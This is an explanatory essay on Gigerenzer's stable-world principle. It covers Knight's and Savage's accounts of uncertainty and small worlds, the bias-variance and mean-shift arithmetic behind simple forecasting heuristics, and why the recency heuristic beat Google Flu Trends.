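# The stable-world principle and whether foundation models escape it

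## What does the stable-world principle say?

The stable-world principle is the claim that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with large amounts of data (Gigerenzer, 2023). In other situations, they may do no better than simple rules or human judgment. Human intelligence, Gigerenzer argues, evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, has long studied how people decide when time and information are short. He set out the principle for general readers in the 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* and restated it for psychologists in *Psychological AI* (2023).

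Gigerenzer's standard examples of stable situations are games. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview about the book, he named Go and chess, "where we have no change". The 2023 article adds the quiz show Jeopardy!, which IBM's Watson program won against two human champions. His examples of unstable situations are the spread of flu, recidivism (whether an offender will offend again), the future of fragile families, and elections, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016. He reports that for recidivism and fragile families, simple algorithms with a few cues typically match complex ones and need less data. For flu, he and three colleagues found that a forecast based only on the latest weekly figure beat Google's.

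The quiz show is a slightly awkward fit for that list, since its world was stable partly because people had narrowed it. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, Gigerenzer himself points out that Watson won an altered game that left out certain kinds of question.

"Work best" could mean that complex algorithms do better on stable problems than on unstable ones. Hardly anyone would dispute that, since the same is true of people and simple rules. It could also mean, more boldly, that complex algorithms beat simple methods on stable problems but lose that advantage on unstable ones. Gigerenzer endorsed the bolder claim in an interview with the AI company Fractal, saying he saw no evidence that deep learning does better under uncertainty than the simple rules people use. He advised anyone offered an AI tool by a vendor for an uncertain situation to avoid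 it and solve the problem without it.

He has also briefly applied the principle to language models. The notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* quote him as saying that such models "work by correlations between words", which is not understanding, and that AI works well "where tomorrow is like yesterday". They list translation beside chess as a place where AI works. Translation is not well-defined in the way chess is, because no rule book fixes the one correct translation of a sentence. But there are a huge number of examples to learn from, and the two languages change slowly.

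### Risk, ambiguity and uncertainty

Gigerenzer took his central distinction, between risk and uncertainty, from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed calling uncertainty "risk" when it can be measured and keeping the word "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. He argued that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Knight wanted to explain why profit exists, given that perfect competition should push prices down to costs. If shippers know that one cargo in a hundred sinks, they can all count the loss as a cost, so none of them profits from it. Profit therefore requires uncertainty that people can't measure and count as a cost in this way.

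Gigerenzer distinguishes risk, ambiguity and uncertainty using two sets. Let S be the set of all future states of the world that bear on a decision, and C the set of all their consequences. If the decision maker knows both sets completely, the pair (S, C) is a small world. The situation is then one of risk if the decision maker also knows the probabilities, and one of ambiguity if not. Under uncertainty, the pair (S, C) is incomplete or changes in unexpected ways. Gigerenzer calls this a large world and holds that nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities to it, not even subjective ones. Probabilities must add up to one over a complete list of possibilities, which a large world lacks.

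Knight's line falls in a different place. He asked only whether one can measure the probability, so his "uncertainty" takes in ambiguity as well.

A trip to the airport can illustrate all three conditions. A traveller can take a taxi for €40, which always arrives in time, or a train for €10. If the train fails, she misses her flight and pays €300 for another. Suppose she knows from years of records that 5 in 100 trains fail. This is risk, and she can calculate that the train costs her 10 + 0.05 × 300 = €25 on average, so she takes the train.

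Now suppose the line opened yesterday. The states and costs are the same, but there is no record, so she faces ambiguity. She can still work out that the train is cheaper on average if its chance of failing, p, is below 10%, because 10 + 300p is less than 40 only when p is less than 0.1, but she has to guess whether it is. She might also refuse to guess and take the taxi because it costs €40 at worst, while the train could cost €310.

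Now suppose the airline went bankrupt overnight. Her table had two states, "train runs" and "train fails", and both assumed a flight. A catch-all row for "something else" would have helped little, because she could not have filled in the costs. Habits such as leaving early, buying refundable tickets, or checking the news before she sets out would help.

Habits like these are heuristics, which *Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) defines as tools that ignore information to reach fast decisions that are still accurate and robust under uncertainty. No heuristic works everywhere, and ecological rationality is the study of which decision strategies work well in which environments. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) traces the idea to the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Simon used the term "bounded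 rationality", but by the 1990s economists used it to mean optimization under constraints and psychologists used it to mean irrationality, so Gigerenzer coined "ecological rationality".

Gigerenzer's favourite illustration is a pair of choices. The psychologists Nisbett and Ross asked readers to choose between a Volvo and a Saab, given that one Volvo and a dozen Saabs had broken down among several hundred of each, and that a neighbour's new Volvo broke down yesterday. One more breakdown barely changes the record, so one should buy the Volvo. Gigerenzer keeps the numbers but makes the choice about whether a child should play in the river or climb trees. Among many hundred children, one had an accident in the river and a dozen fell out of trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. No sensible parent would now choose the river because of its long-run record. The latest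 event adds almost nothing to past data in a stable world, but it can be the only thing worth knowing when the world has changed.

In Gigerenzer's river example, Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence, leads to a bad decision if the parent has ruled out beforehand that the river could change. A parent who had given even a tiny probability to a crocodile moving in would raise it steeply on hearing the news and keep the child on land. Gigerenzer is therefore too quick to present the river as a case where Bayesian updating leads to bad decisions.

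### Can one always assign a probability?

The crocodile example leads to the most serious objection to the scheme. Bayesians hold that a rational person can put a subjective probability on anything, a number that expresses a degree of belief and doesn't have to be based on records. If so, ambiguity is a kind of risk, and perhaps uncertainty is too. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction for this reason, as the economist John Kay recounts in *Radical Uncertainty*, an essay about his book with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. Friedman thought economists could treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

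The argument behind this is the Dutch book, which Kay credits to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. If someone will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the train runs, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, a bookmaker can sell her both. She then spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1, whether or not the train runs. She can rule out such guaranteed losses only if her prices obey the laws of probability, and prices that do can be read as her subjective probabilities.

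Kay and King answer that rational people do not bet on most things. If you ask a rational person which horse will win a race five years from now, they say "I don't know", and no bookmaker can profit from that. Kay adds that anyone who offers you a bet probably knows more than you do. He grants that further inquiry can resolve some uncertainty, and that probabilities can describe some of it because the outcomes come from a process that stays the same, as in card games or motor accidents. He and King call the rest radical uncertainty. In their book, published in March 2020, they warned readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay nonetheless thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

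Refusing to bet is only a partial answer, because the traveller still has to get to the airport. By boarding the untried train, she acts as if its chance of failing were below 10%, whether or not she would name a figure. A stronger defence of Kay and King is that the Dutch book shows only that a person's probabilities should be consistent. Someone whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can still be badly wrong about trains, and consistency will not reveal a possibility she has not thought of.

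The pandemic example also shows how loosely people use these terms. Kay insists that the pandemic was imaginable, since many people had foreseen one. It was a known possibility with no credible probability, so it is ambiguity by Gigerenzer's definitions, but Kay and King call it radical uncertainty.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave subjective probability its standard axioms, and both Gigerenzer and the Bayesians claim him as an authority. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) is a reply to Kay and King by Savage's son, who explains that his father meant the axioms to yield optimal choices only in what he called small worlds. The critics agree with Savage's son about this, and the dispute is with later economists who dropped the restriction. But Savage and Gigerenzer mean different things by "small world".

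*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) begins with the example of making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. You can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each act has a consequence in each state. For example, breaking the egg into the bowl gives you a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and spoils the other five if it is rotten. Acts also include later decisions, so "break into bowl" really stands for several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, having toast. You therefore choose only once, and what you choose is a plan that covers every contingency.

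Savage summed up this way of deciding in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before you leap would mean choosing a policy now for every detail of one's life. He called that "utterly ridiculous" because no one could come close to doing it. He said that planning a picnic or playing chess this way was also beyond our power, even after narrowing the states and acts as far as is reasonable. So people cross bridges as they come to them, which for Savage means artificially confining attention to a world small enough for the "Look before you leap" principle to be applied. He could give no general rule for choosing such a world and thought it a matter of judgment and experience.

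Savage defines a small world in terms of the grand world, which is the set of all possible states, each specified in every detail. A small world divides that set into pieces and treats each piece as a single state. For example, "the egg is rotten" is one piece, containing every possible world with a rotten egg in it, however else those worlds differ. Consequences are coarse too, and each one that is treated as certain in the small world is a gamble in the grand one. In another of Savage's examples, a man named Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The worth of the convertible depends on whether he gets the warm vacation he hopes for, and the worth of the money depends on inflation.

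This coarseness can distort the probabilities. Let P(B) be the probability that Jones really gives to an event B, and let D be the advantage of one prize over another, in units of utility. The probability that his choices inside the small world will reveal is, by a formula that Savage derives,

Q(B) = P(B) × E(D | B) / E(D),

where E(D) is the average advantage and E(D | B) the average advantage if B happens. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer as likely as not, and values the convertible above the sedan by 3 units in a warm summer and by 1 in a cool one. The average advantage is 2, so Q is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. An observer who takes a convertible to be the same prize in all weathers will conclude from his bets that Jones is 75% sure of a warm summer, when he is 50% sure. The small world is faithful only if the value of its prizes does not depend on the events inside it. Savage admitted that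 he had no practical way to check this without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and called that a ground for caution.

Gigerenzer uses "small world" for a kind of situation, such as a lottery but not a flu season. Savage uses it for a simplification that somebody makes. A person can simplify almost any decision into a small world, at the risk of leaving out the wrong things. Gigerenzer's definition also requires the consequences to be perfectly known, but Savage's does not, and in Savage's example of Jones they never are. On Savage's view, the designers of a forecasting algorithm always build a small world when they choose its variables, so the useful question is whether what they left out will start to matter.

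### Why chess is the awkward case

The two usages differ most over chess, which Savage cites as a problem too big for his theory and Gigerenzer treats as the model of a stable world. Neth and Gigerenzer obscure this difference when they write that Savage excluded even a picnic because unexpected things may happen. Savage's stated reason, which he gives for the picnic and chess together, is that one would have to consider too many plans and states. Chess has no unexpected events in the relevant sense, because its pieces never gain new moves.

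More recently, Gigerenzer himself has distinguished ill-defined situations of uncertainty, such as the launch of a new product, from well-defined situations of intractability, such as chess, where neither people nor computers can calculate the best course of action. Further distinctions are needed, because "stable world" combines four properties that often occur separately. A problem is well-defined if one can list its states and consequences or generate them from rules. It is stable if the process that produces the outcomes stays the same over time. It may also be rich in data. Finally, it is tractable if someone can compute the best answer with the time and computing power available.

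| Problem | Well-defined | Stable | Rich in data | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet at roulette | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess | yes | yes | yes, since programs can play themselves | no |
| Translation | no | largely | yes | no agreed optimum to compute |
| Next week's flu visits | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Presidential election | yes | no | no, few past cases | yes |
| Launch of a new product | no | no | no | no agreed optimum to compute |

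Chess is intractable, which puts it outside Savage's theory, yet it is the leading example of what complex algorithms can do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a great many lines of play and picked a good one, without computing perfect play. Fast machines seem to gain the most over people on intractable problems. Intractability also doesn't neatly mark where simple rules work. Gigerenzer notes that heuristic principles have helped programs learn Tetris, which is well-defined but intractable, and concludes that such principles may be useful more widely than he had assumed.

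Flu lacks a different property, stability. A forecaster can list every possible value of next week's figure, from 0 to 100 percent of doctor visits, and has plenty of data, but can't be sure that this season will follow the pattern of earlier ones. Of the four properties, stability appears to matter most in Gigerenzer's examples, although his (S, C) definition of a small world is mainly a test of whether a problem is well-defined. Recidivism fits none of the columns well. The outcome is clear and the records are plentiful, and a simple rule may match a complex one merely because the available facts about a defendant are weak predictors of what he will do, whether or not the world is changing.

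Statisticians have more precise terms for some of these ideas. Nonstationarity is change over time in the process that generates the data. Some of this change is predictable. Flu rises every winter, for example, and a model can learn that. Gigerenzer is concerned with change that could not be foreseen from past data. Overfitting means fitting accidental features of past data that will not recur, and the risk grows with the number of quantities a model has to estimate. To check for overfitting, researchers usually hold back a random part of the data and test the model on it. Gigerenzer objects that this creates a small world, because the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. He asks for out-of-population prediction, in which a model makes forecasts for a later period or a group of people that differs from the one it was fitted to, as when a hospital uses a risk score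 that another hospital developed.

### The question that foundation models raise

All these examples concern algorithms that engineers built for one task, usually from past data on that task. A foundation model, such as the language model GPT-4, is a large model that its developers train once, on broad data, and then apply to many tasks. The pseudonymous blogger Performative Bafflement complains in *Human relevance's last gasp* that the 2022 book discusses none of the GPT models, though GPT-3 came out in 2020. The 2023 article mentions GPT-4 only in passing, and in it Gigerenzer describes such models as basically counting which passages of words follow which others.

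That description leaves out in-context learning and retrieval, which both bear directly on stability. With in-context learning, a model adapts to examples or observations in its input while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Retrieval looks up current information and adds it to that input. Together they let a model do something like checking the news before leaving, as the traveller does. If the input mentions the crocodile, the model need not rely on the long-run record of accidents in the river.

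The breadth of the training data may also matter. Google's flu model learned from only a few years of flu data, whereas foundation models train on records of many kinds of epidemics, bankruptcies, wars and crashes, along with what people wrote about them at the time. None of these situations was stable, but the ways in which situations change may recur often enough for a model to learn them. They also may not, and the next surprise may resemble nothing in the data. Gigerenzer made stability a condition for the success of complex algorithms. It is unclear whether that condition still applies to a model that has trained on so many past changes and receives current news as input.

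## Why can a simple rule beat a better-informed model when the world changes?

A simple rule can beat a better-informed model when the world changes, even though the model could use some of its extra information to cope with the change. There are two reasons for this, which discussions of the stable-world principle often treat as one. The first is estimation error. A model that has to learn many quantities from few or noisy data will get some of them wrong, which hurts complex models even in a world that never changes. The second is a shift in the mean, after which a model may keep predicting around an average that no longer holds.

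### Estimation error

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to forecast tomorrow's sales, which fluctuate around a fixed mean μ with variance σ². If she predicts the average of the last n days, her expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n. The σ² comes from unpredictable daily variation, and the σ²/n comes from error in estimating μ. If she always predicts some fixed number c instead, her expected squared error is σ² + (μ − c)², which is lower whenever (μ − c)² is less than σ²/n. If the standard deviation is 10 sales, any guess within 5 sales of μ does better than a four-day average, but it has to be within 1 to do better than a 100-day average.

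Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), explain the success of heuristics with the general form of this sum, a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

A forecasting method can make different predictions when given different samples from the same source. Bias is the gap between its average prediction across those samples and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. The shopkeeper's fixed guess is biased, but it has no variance because it stays the same whatever the sample. Her average changes with the sample and has no bias.

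Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often, so each increase in degree improved the fit to the sample. Predictions for other days were best at degree 4 and got worse beyond it, because the extra bends fitted chance variation in the sample. They then invented a location whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial could match the true curve.

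Tallying applies the same idea to weights. Multiple regression, the usual statistical method, estimates a separate weight for each cue (a fact that might help predict the outcome). Tallying learns only whether each cue counts for or against the outcome. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a version that counts a cue's correct predictions (R) and wrong ones (W), calculates (R − W)/(R + W), and keeps only the sign, so every cue has a weight of plus one or minus one.

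When the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in the 1970s that weighting cues equally, known as tallying, could match or beat regression, distinguished members of his audiences told him this was impossible. His early comparisons were flawed because they tested regression, but not tallying, on new data. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in a comparison across 20 data sets. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. Regression fitted the known data better, but tallying made better predictions on average. According to earlier work cited by Gigerenzer and Brighton, tallying does well when the cues explain no more than about half of the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated. Correlation helps because it is hard to estimate separate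 weights for cues that rise and fall together, and errors in those weights have little effect on the predictions.

Equal weights also do well when forecasters combine several forecasts. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights give the smallest error variance if and only if the variance of each forecast's errors, plus their covariances with the errors of all the others, comes to the same total for every forecast (a covariance measures how far two forecasts go wrong together). Otherwise some unequal weights would be better, but the forecaster has to estimate them, and small mistakes in the covariances can change the weights a lot. Feng and colleagues tested blends of equal and estimated weights on forecasts of American stock returns. The blend their method chose was close to equal weights for forecasts one month ahead and moved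 towards the estimated weights at longer horizons.

The tallying results do not depend on the world changing. Czerlinski and colleagues fitted their models to one part of each data set and tested them on the rest, which is the kind of test that Gigerenzer says creates a small world. Tallying won because the data were scarce relative to the number of cues. Its success supports the part of the stable-world principle about large amounts of data, but provides little evidence about stability.

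A model with many parameters does not always have a large variance. Ben Taieb and Taylor point out in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that a neural network can be big enough to fit its training data exactly and still predict new cases well, sometimes better than a smaller network. The classical trade-off between bias and variance does not explain this. But they knew of no studies of the effect in forecasting, and good results on new cases from the same source would not show that a network can predict well after conditions change.

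### A shift in the mean

In *Economic Forecasting*, the econometricians Hendry and Clements (2001) list nine sources of forecast error, including bad data and badly estimated coefficients, and conclude that shifts in means and trends harm forecasts most.

Let y = μ + ε in each period, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent across periods. Suppose a forecaster knows μ exactly and predicts it. Her expected squared error is σ², the lowest any forecast can achieve. Then the mean moves by Δ and she doesn't notice. Her forecasts are now off by Δ as well as by the noise, so her expected squared error rises to σ² + Δ² and stays there until she changes her estimate of the mean.

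The recency heuristic predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. While the mean is constant, the heuristic's error is the difference between two independent noise terms, so its expected squared error is 2σ². This rises to 2σ² + Δ² in the period when the mean shifts, then returns to 2σ² in the next period because the latest value now reflects the new mean. From then on, recency beats predicting the old mean if 2σ² < σ² + Δ², that is, if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

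Suppose μ moves from 2 to 5 and σ is 1, so Δ² is 9. The table gives the expected squared errors, along with those of a moving average that predicts the mean of the last four values.

| Period | Old mean | Recency | Four-period average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Period of the shift | 10 | 11 | 10.25 |
| 1 period after | 10 | 2 | 6.31 |
| 2 periods after | 10 | 2 | 3.50 |
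| 3 periods after | 10 | 2 | 1.81 |
| 4 or more periods after | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

The moving average cancels out much of the noise, but after a shift it takes four periods to drop all the data from the old mean. Whether it beats recency depends on how often the mean shifts. If the mean jumps by 3 every ten periods, recency has the smaller total error (29 against 29.4). If it jumps by 3 every eleven periods, the moving average has the smaller error (30.6 against 31). A longer average is less noisy but slower to adjust. If 100 periods precede the shift, an average of all past data will have moved only halfway to the new mean 100 periods later.

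Recency does worst of the three in the period of the shift itself. It recovers quickly from a shift but does not predict one. Hendry and Clements note that no method can protect against breaks that occur after the forecast is made, so quick rules have their biggest advantage at short horizons. They cite a study of Norway's central bank in which crude extrapolations were more accurate than the bank's economic model up to four quarters ahead, but less accurate at twelve quarters.

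Real economic models can produce even odder forecasts than the old mean in the table. Many contain a term that pulls the forecast back towards a long-run average. After a lasting rise, such a model forecasts a fall towards the old average, so its forecasts are consistently too low. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that these one-sided errors persist even if the model described the economy perfectly before the shift. They also show that a change in the effects of a model's variables does less harm if the overall mean of the outcome stays the same, because forecasts become less accurate without being consistently too high or too low.

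### Simplicity or adaptability?

In the table, recency and the old mean are both about as simple as a forecast can be, but only recency recovers from the shift. Castle (2021) built her case on this point in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. She was responding to a paper in which Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared recency with Google's flu forecasts and recommended simple rules as benchmarks for complex ones. She agreed that forecasters should run such tests, but argued that Gigerenzer and his colleagues "conflate simplicity with adaptability". Hendry and Clements had made the same argument about forecasting competitions twenty years earlier. They argued that the methods that did well adapted quickly to shifts in means and trends, and that most adaptive methods so far just happened to be simple.

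Castle's first counterexample is the model y = μ + ε, which she calls one of the simplest imaginable. It is generally useless for data whose level moves. Hendry and Clements add the straight-line trend, another simple model with a poor forecasting record. Castle also points out that recency fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases start at 100 and double every week, recency predicts 100 when the true figure is 200, then 200 when it is 400, so the shortfall doubles each week.

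She also did not accept that recency was the best way to forecast flu. She cited work by the econometrician Jurgen Doornik, who found that the level of flu in quiet periods is a good guide to the coming winter. If flu is unusually common at Thanksgiving, when levels are normally very low, a bad winter is likely. A rule that only repeats last week's figure can't use this information.

Gigerenzer's group responded in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022). They accepted Castle's analysis of the mean shift and treated it as a contribution to their own programme, because it identifies an environment in which recency works. In their view, the question had always been which model suits which situation, rather than whether simple or complex models are more accurate. They distinguished adaptability, which is a property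 of a single model, from ecological rationality, which concerns the choice among models.

They also offered the trend-recency heuristic, which handles growth better by predicting that the latest change will repeat. After 100 and then 200 cases, it predicts 300. If the true figure is 400, that is closer than recency's 200. But the rule is more sensitive to noise. When the mean is constant, its expected squared error is 6σ², three times that of recency. In the table's example, its average forecast just after the jump from 2 to 5 would be 8. A family of rules between these two adds only a fraction of the latest change. On the flu data, the choice of fraction made little difference, with average errors between 8.7% and 10.4% across the whole range.

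The sharper disagreement was about overfitting. Castle argued that forecasters can control it by being strict about which variables they keep. If they start with 10,000 irrelevant variables and demand significance at the 0.0001 level, they will keep one on average, though this strictness may also discard relevant variables with weak effects. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that she had given no evidence that this works in practice, and that Google's model had failed even though Google cut 50 million search terms to 45. They added that recency has no free parameters, so by definition it cannot overfit.

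That last point is correct, but it does not explain why recency copes with change. Their own comparison included a benchmark that always predicts zero flu visits, which also has no free parameters but does not adapt at all. Their claim that strict selection can't protect a model from unexpected shocks is stronger. If so, overfitting was not the only problem with Google's model, which supports Castle's explanation. Her word "adaptable" still needs to be more specific, because a rule can adapt to one kind of change and not another. Recency copes with jumps but fails in steady growth, so a forecaster needs some idea of which kind of change to expect before choosing a rule.

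### When to ignore the long-run record

Gigerenzer uses the example of a crocodile in the river to defend people who disregard base rates (how often something happened in the past). The arithmetic of the mean shift applies here too. Ignoring the base rate helps when a change is large compared with ordinary fluctuation and lasts, and a crocodile that has moved into the river meets both conditions. If someone had caught it this morning, the old record of accidents would be a good guide again. With a one-period spike, the recency heuristic misses twice, once when the spike arrives and again after it has gone, whereas a forecast based on the old mean misses only once.

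How surprising the news is also matters. The record of past accidents gave no reason to expect a crocodile. If the neighbour's child had slipped on a rock and drowned, the parent would have had much less reason to stop relying on the record.

The recency heuristic treats all these cases alike. It follows the latest observation however ordinary it is, so its expected squared error is 2σ² when the mean is stable. A forecaster can do better by keeping the old mean until an observation falls implausibly far from it. In the example in the table, if the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations would set off a false alarm about once in 80 periods. It would catch the move from 2 to 5 at the first new observation about 69% of the time. Hendry and Clements similarly suggest testing economic models for a break first, and adjusting the model's constant by its latest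 errors only if the test finds one. Such a rule is more complex than recency and needs more past data, because the forecaster has to know how much observations ordinarily fluctuate.

### Slow models and large models

The arithmetic of the mean shift does not depend on a model's size. A model adapts slowly if it relies on an average that new observations barely move. Large models often adapt slowly because their makers choose to fit them to long histories and refit them rarely.

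Castle and colleagues describe one remedy, called differencing. Suppose weekly doctor visits follow y = μ + βx + ε, where x is 1 in school holidays and 0 otherwise. Instead of predicting μ + βx, the forecaster takes last week's figure and adds β times the change in x. The forecast no longer contains μ, so a shift in μ affects it only in the week the shift happens. In other weeks the expected squared error is 2σ², the same as for recency when x doesn't change. When a holiday begins or ends, recency's error rises to 2σ² + β² because it ignores the holiday effect. A differenced model includes that effect and recovers from a shift just as fast. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, because the forecaster constantly accepts more noise in return for less bias after a break.

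Differencing does not help if β changes. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines when, under that kind of change, a linear model, which just adds up weighted variables, predicts better than a flexible model that also learns curves and interactions, if both are used in a new setting such as another hospital. Let G be the average squared size of the nonlinear pattern that the flexible model learned in the old setting, and suppose that a fraction a of the pattern carries over to the new one. The linear model misses the part that carries over, which adds a²G to its average squared error, while the flexible model wrongly predicts the part that does not, which adds (1 − a)²G. The linear model therefore predicts better if a is below one half.

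Scarce data raise that threshold. If V_F and V_L are the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model, then under some simplifying assumptions the linear model wins when

a < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L)/(2G).

With G = 4, V_F = 3 and V_L = 1, the threshold is 0.75, so the linear model can win even if 70% of the pattern survives the move. With enough data, the estimation errors nearly vanish and the flexible model wins in the same case, with an error of 0.36 against the linear model's 1.96. The result also assumes that the linear part of the relationship stays the same. Lin and colleagues stress that being linear offers no protection if that part changes too.

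A large model can reduce its estimation error by learning from many series at once. Ben Taieb and Taylor suggested training a single disease model on data from many regions. Such a model can be more complex with less risk of overfitting, and because outbreaks spread at different speeds in different places, it could learn how they tend to unfold. Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing against simple heuristics in unstable environments. The model would still have to respond quickly to the latest observations after a shift. Its designers could arrange this by differencing, or the model might learn to do it from shifts in its training data.

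## Did a single data point really beat Google Flu Trends?

A forecast that repeated the latest official flu figure beat Google Flu Trends by a wide margin. Gigerenzer treats this as evidence for the stable-world principle, but Google's model could have lost because it was complex, because it relied on search queries, or because its original version ignored the official figures published each week. Later studies point mainly to the missing official figures. Complex models that use them now beat the simple rule in live contests, and an AI system wrote the programs that produced the most accurate flu forecasts in the winter of 2025–26.

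### How Google's model worked and failed

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly counts from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers and calculates the share of their patients who came in with a fever and a cough or sore throat. It publishes the figure each Friday, six days after the week ends. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, estimated the same figure sooner. People who feel ill often search for their symptoms, and Google could count those searches as they happened.

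*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built Flu Trends. The engineers started with 50 million search queries, kept 45 whose frequency had risen and fallen with the CDC's flu figures, and combined these in a linear formula. They fitted the formula to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on 2007–08, when its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. This doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because correlation ignores a constant error. Estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

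In 2009 a new virus, swine flu, spread in the summer, and the model underestimated flu. All its training data came from years when flu peaked in winter. Some of its 45 search queries may have tracked winter more than flu, though outsiders could not check this because Google never published the list. Google then increased the queries to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013 the model overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, in some cases by more than 50%. The engineers asked "is our model too simple?" and updated it again in 2013 and 2014. Google closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

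These two failures probably had different causes. In 2009 the virus spread at an unusual time of year. In the later period, news reports may have led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, so the same number of searches meant fewer sick people. The season-by-season errors in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) fit this explanation. The same version of the model produced the estimates for 2009–10 and 2012–13. In 2009–10, the swine flu winter, it came closer to matching the accuracy of CDC's own early figures than in any other season studied. In 2012–13 its mean squared error was more than ten times as large as in any other season.

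### The comparison with recency

Gigerenzer and his three co-authors tested the recency heuristic on the same task, using CDC's most recent report as the forecast for the current week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the whole period for which Google's estimates exist, the heuristic missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. The heuristic was also closer in most weeks in each of ten US regions. Google's first update doesn't seem to have helped, because its average error in the weeks after the update was also 0.38.

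Not every simple rule beat Google Flu Trends. A rule that repeated the figure from the same week of the previous year had an average error of 0.73, nearly twice Google's. Flu seasons differ a lot from year to year, and this rule missed the swine flu as well.

However, no forecaster at the time could have achieved an error of 0.20, because the main comparison gave the recency heuristic CDC's final figures, and CDC revises each figure for weeks as late reports arrive. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the figures CDC first released. They also included a regression that multiplies the latest figure by one number and adds another, re-estimating both numbers every week.

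| Method | Average error, final figures (percentage points) | Average error, first-released figures (percentage points) | Average percentage error, first-released figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 | 13% |
| Two-parameter regression | about 0.20 | 0.24 | 12% |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 | 20% |

Recency's error is still smaller than Google's, but now by 36% instead of 47%. The second comparison leaves out most of three quiet summers because no first-released figures survive for those weeks, which may be why Google's error also rises. The regression, which has two parameters, now has the lowest average error, slightly below that of recency, which has none. In the typical week the regression's error was 1.2 times recency's, so it must have avoided some of recency's larger misses in a minority of weeks.

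Google's estimates came out about six days before the official figures, but the recency heuristic was just as quick. The CDC publishes last week's figure on the Friday of the current week, so a forecaster could apply the heuristic that day, and Google finished its estimate on the Saturday. Google had an advantage earlier in the week, because it updated its estimate every day, while on a Wednesday the latest official figure described the week before last. The comparison can't show how good those midweek estimates were, because Google archived only the last one for each week.

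Saying that the heuristic needs only a single data point is also a little misleading, because that point summarizes reports from thousands of clinics. The heuristic can't be used where no such summary is available. For example, CDC did not publish early figures for individual states. Google did estimate flu for each state, though with much larger errors than for whole regions.

### What did Google's model lack?

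Google's developers had proposed the model as a supplement to official reports, so a more useful test is whether the reports and searches together are more accurate than the reports alone. In 2014 David Lazer and three colleagues found that a regression on past CDC reports was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and that combining Google's estimates with those reports reduced the errors.

Suppose Google estimated 3% for last week and the CDC has now reported 2%. If Google's estimate for this week is 3.6%, a forecaster can subtract last week's overshoot and predict 2.6%. The forecaster then needs the searches only to estimate how flu has changed since the last report, much as in the differenced models that Castle and colleagues describe. This correction works well when errors keep the same sign for long periods, and Google's had the same sign in 100 of 108 weeks.

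Kandula and Shaman tested a more elaborate version using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They gave it CDC's last three weekly figures, Google's estimates for the same three weeks, and Google's estimate for the week that CDC had not yet reported. Its mean squared error was 44% lower than Google's overall and 80% lower in 2012–13. Taking the square root to get the typical size of an error, the reductions are about 25% and 55%.

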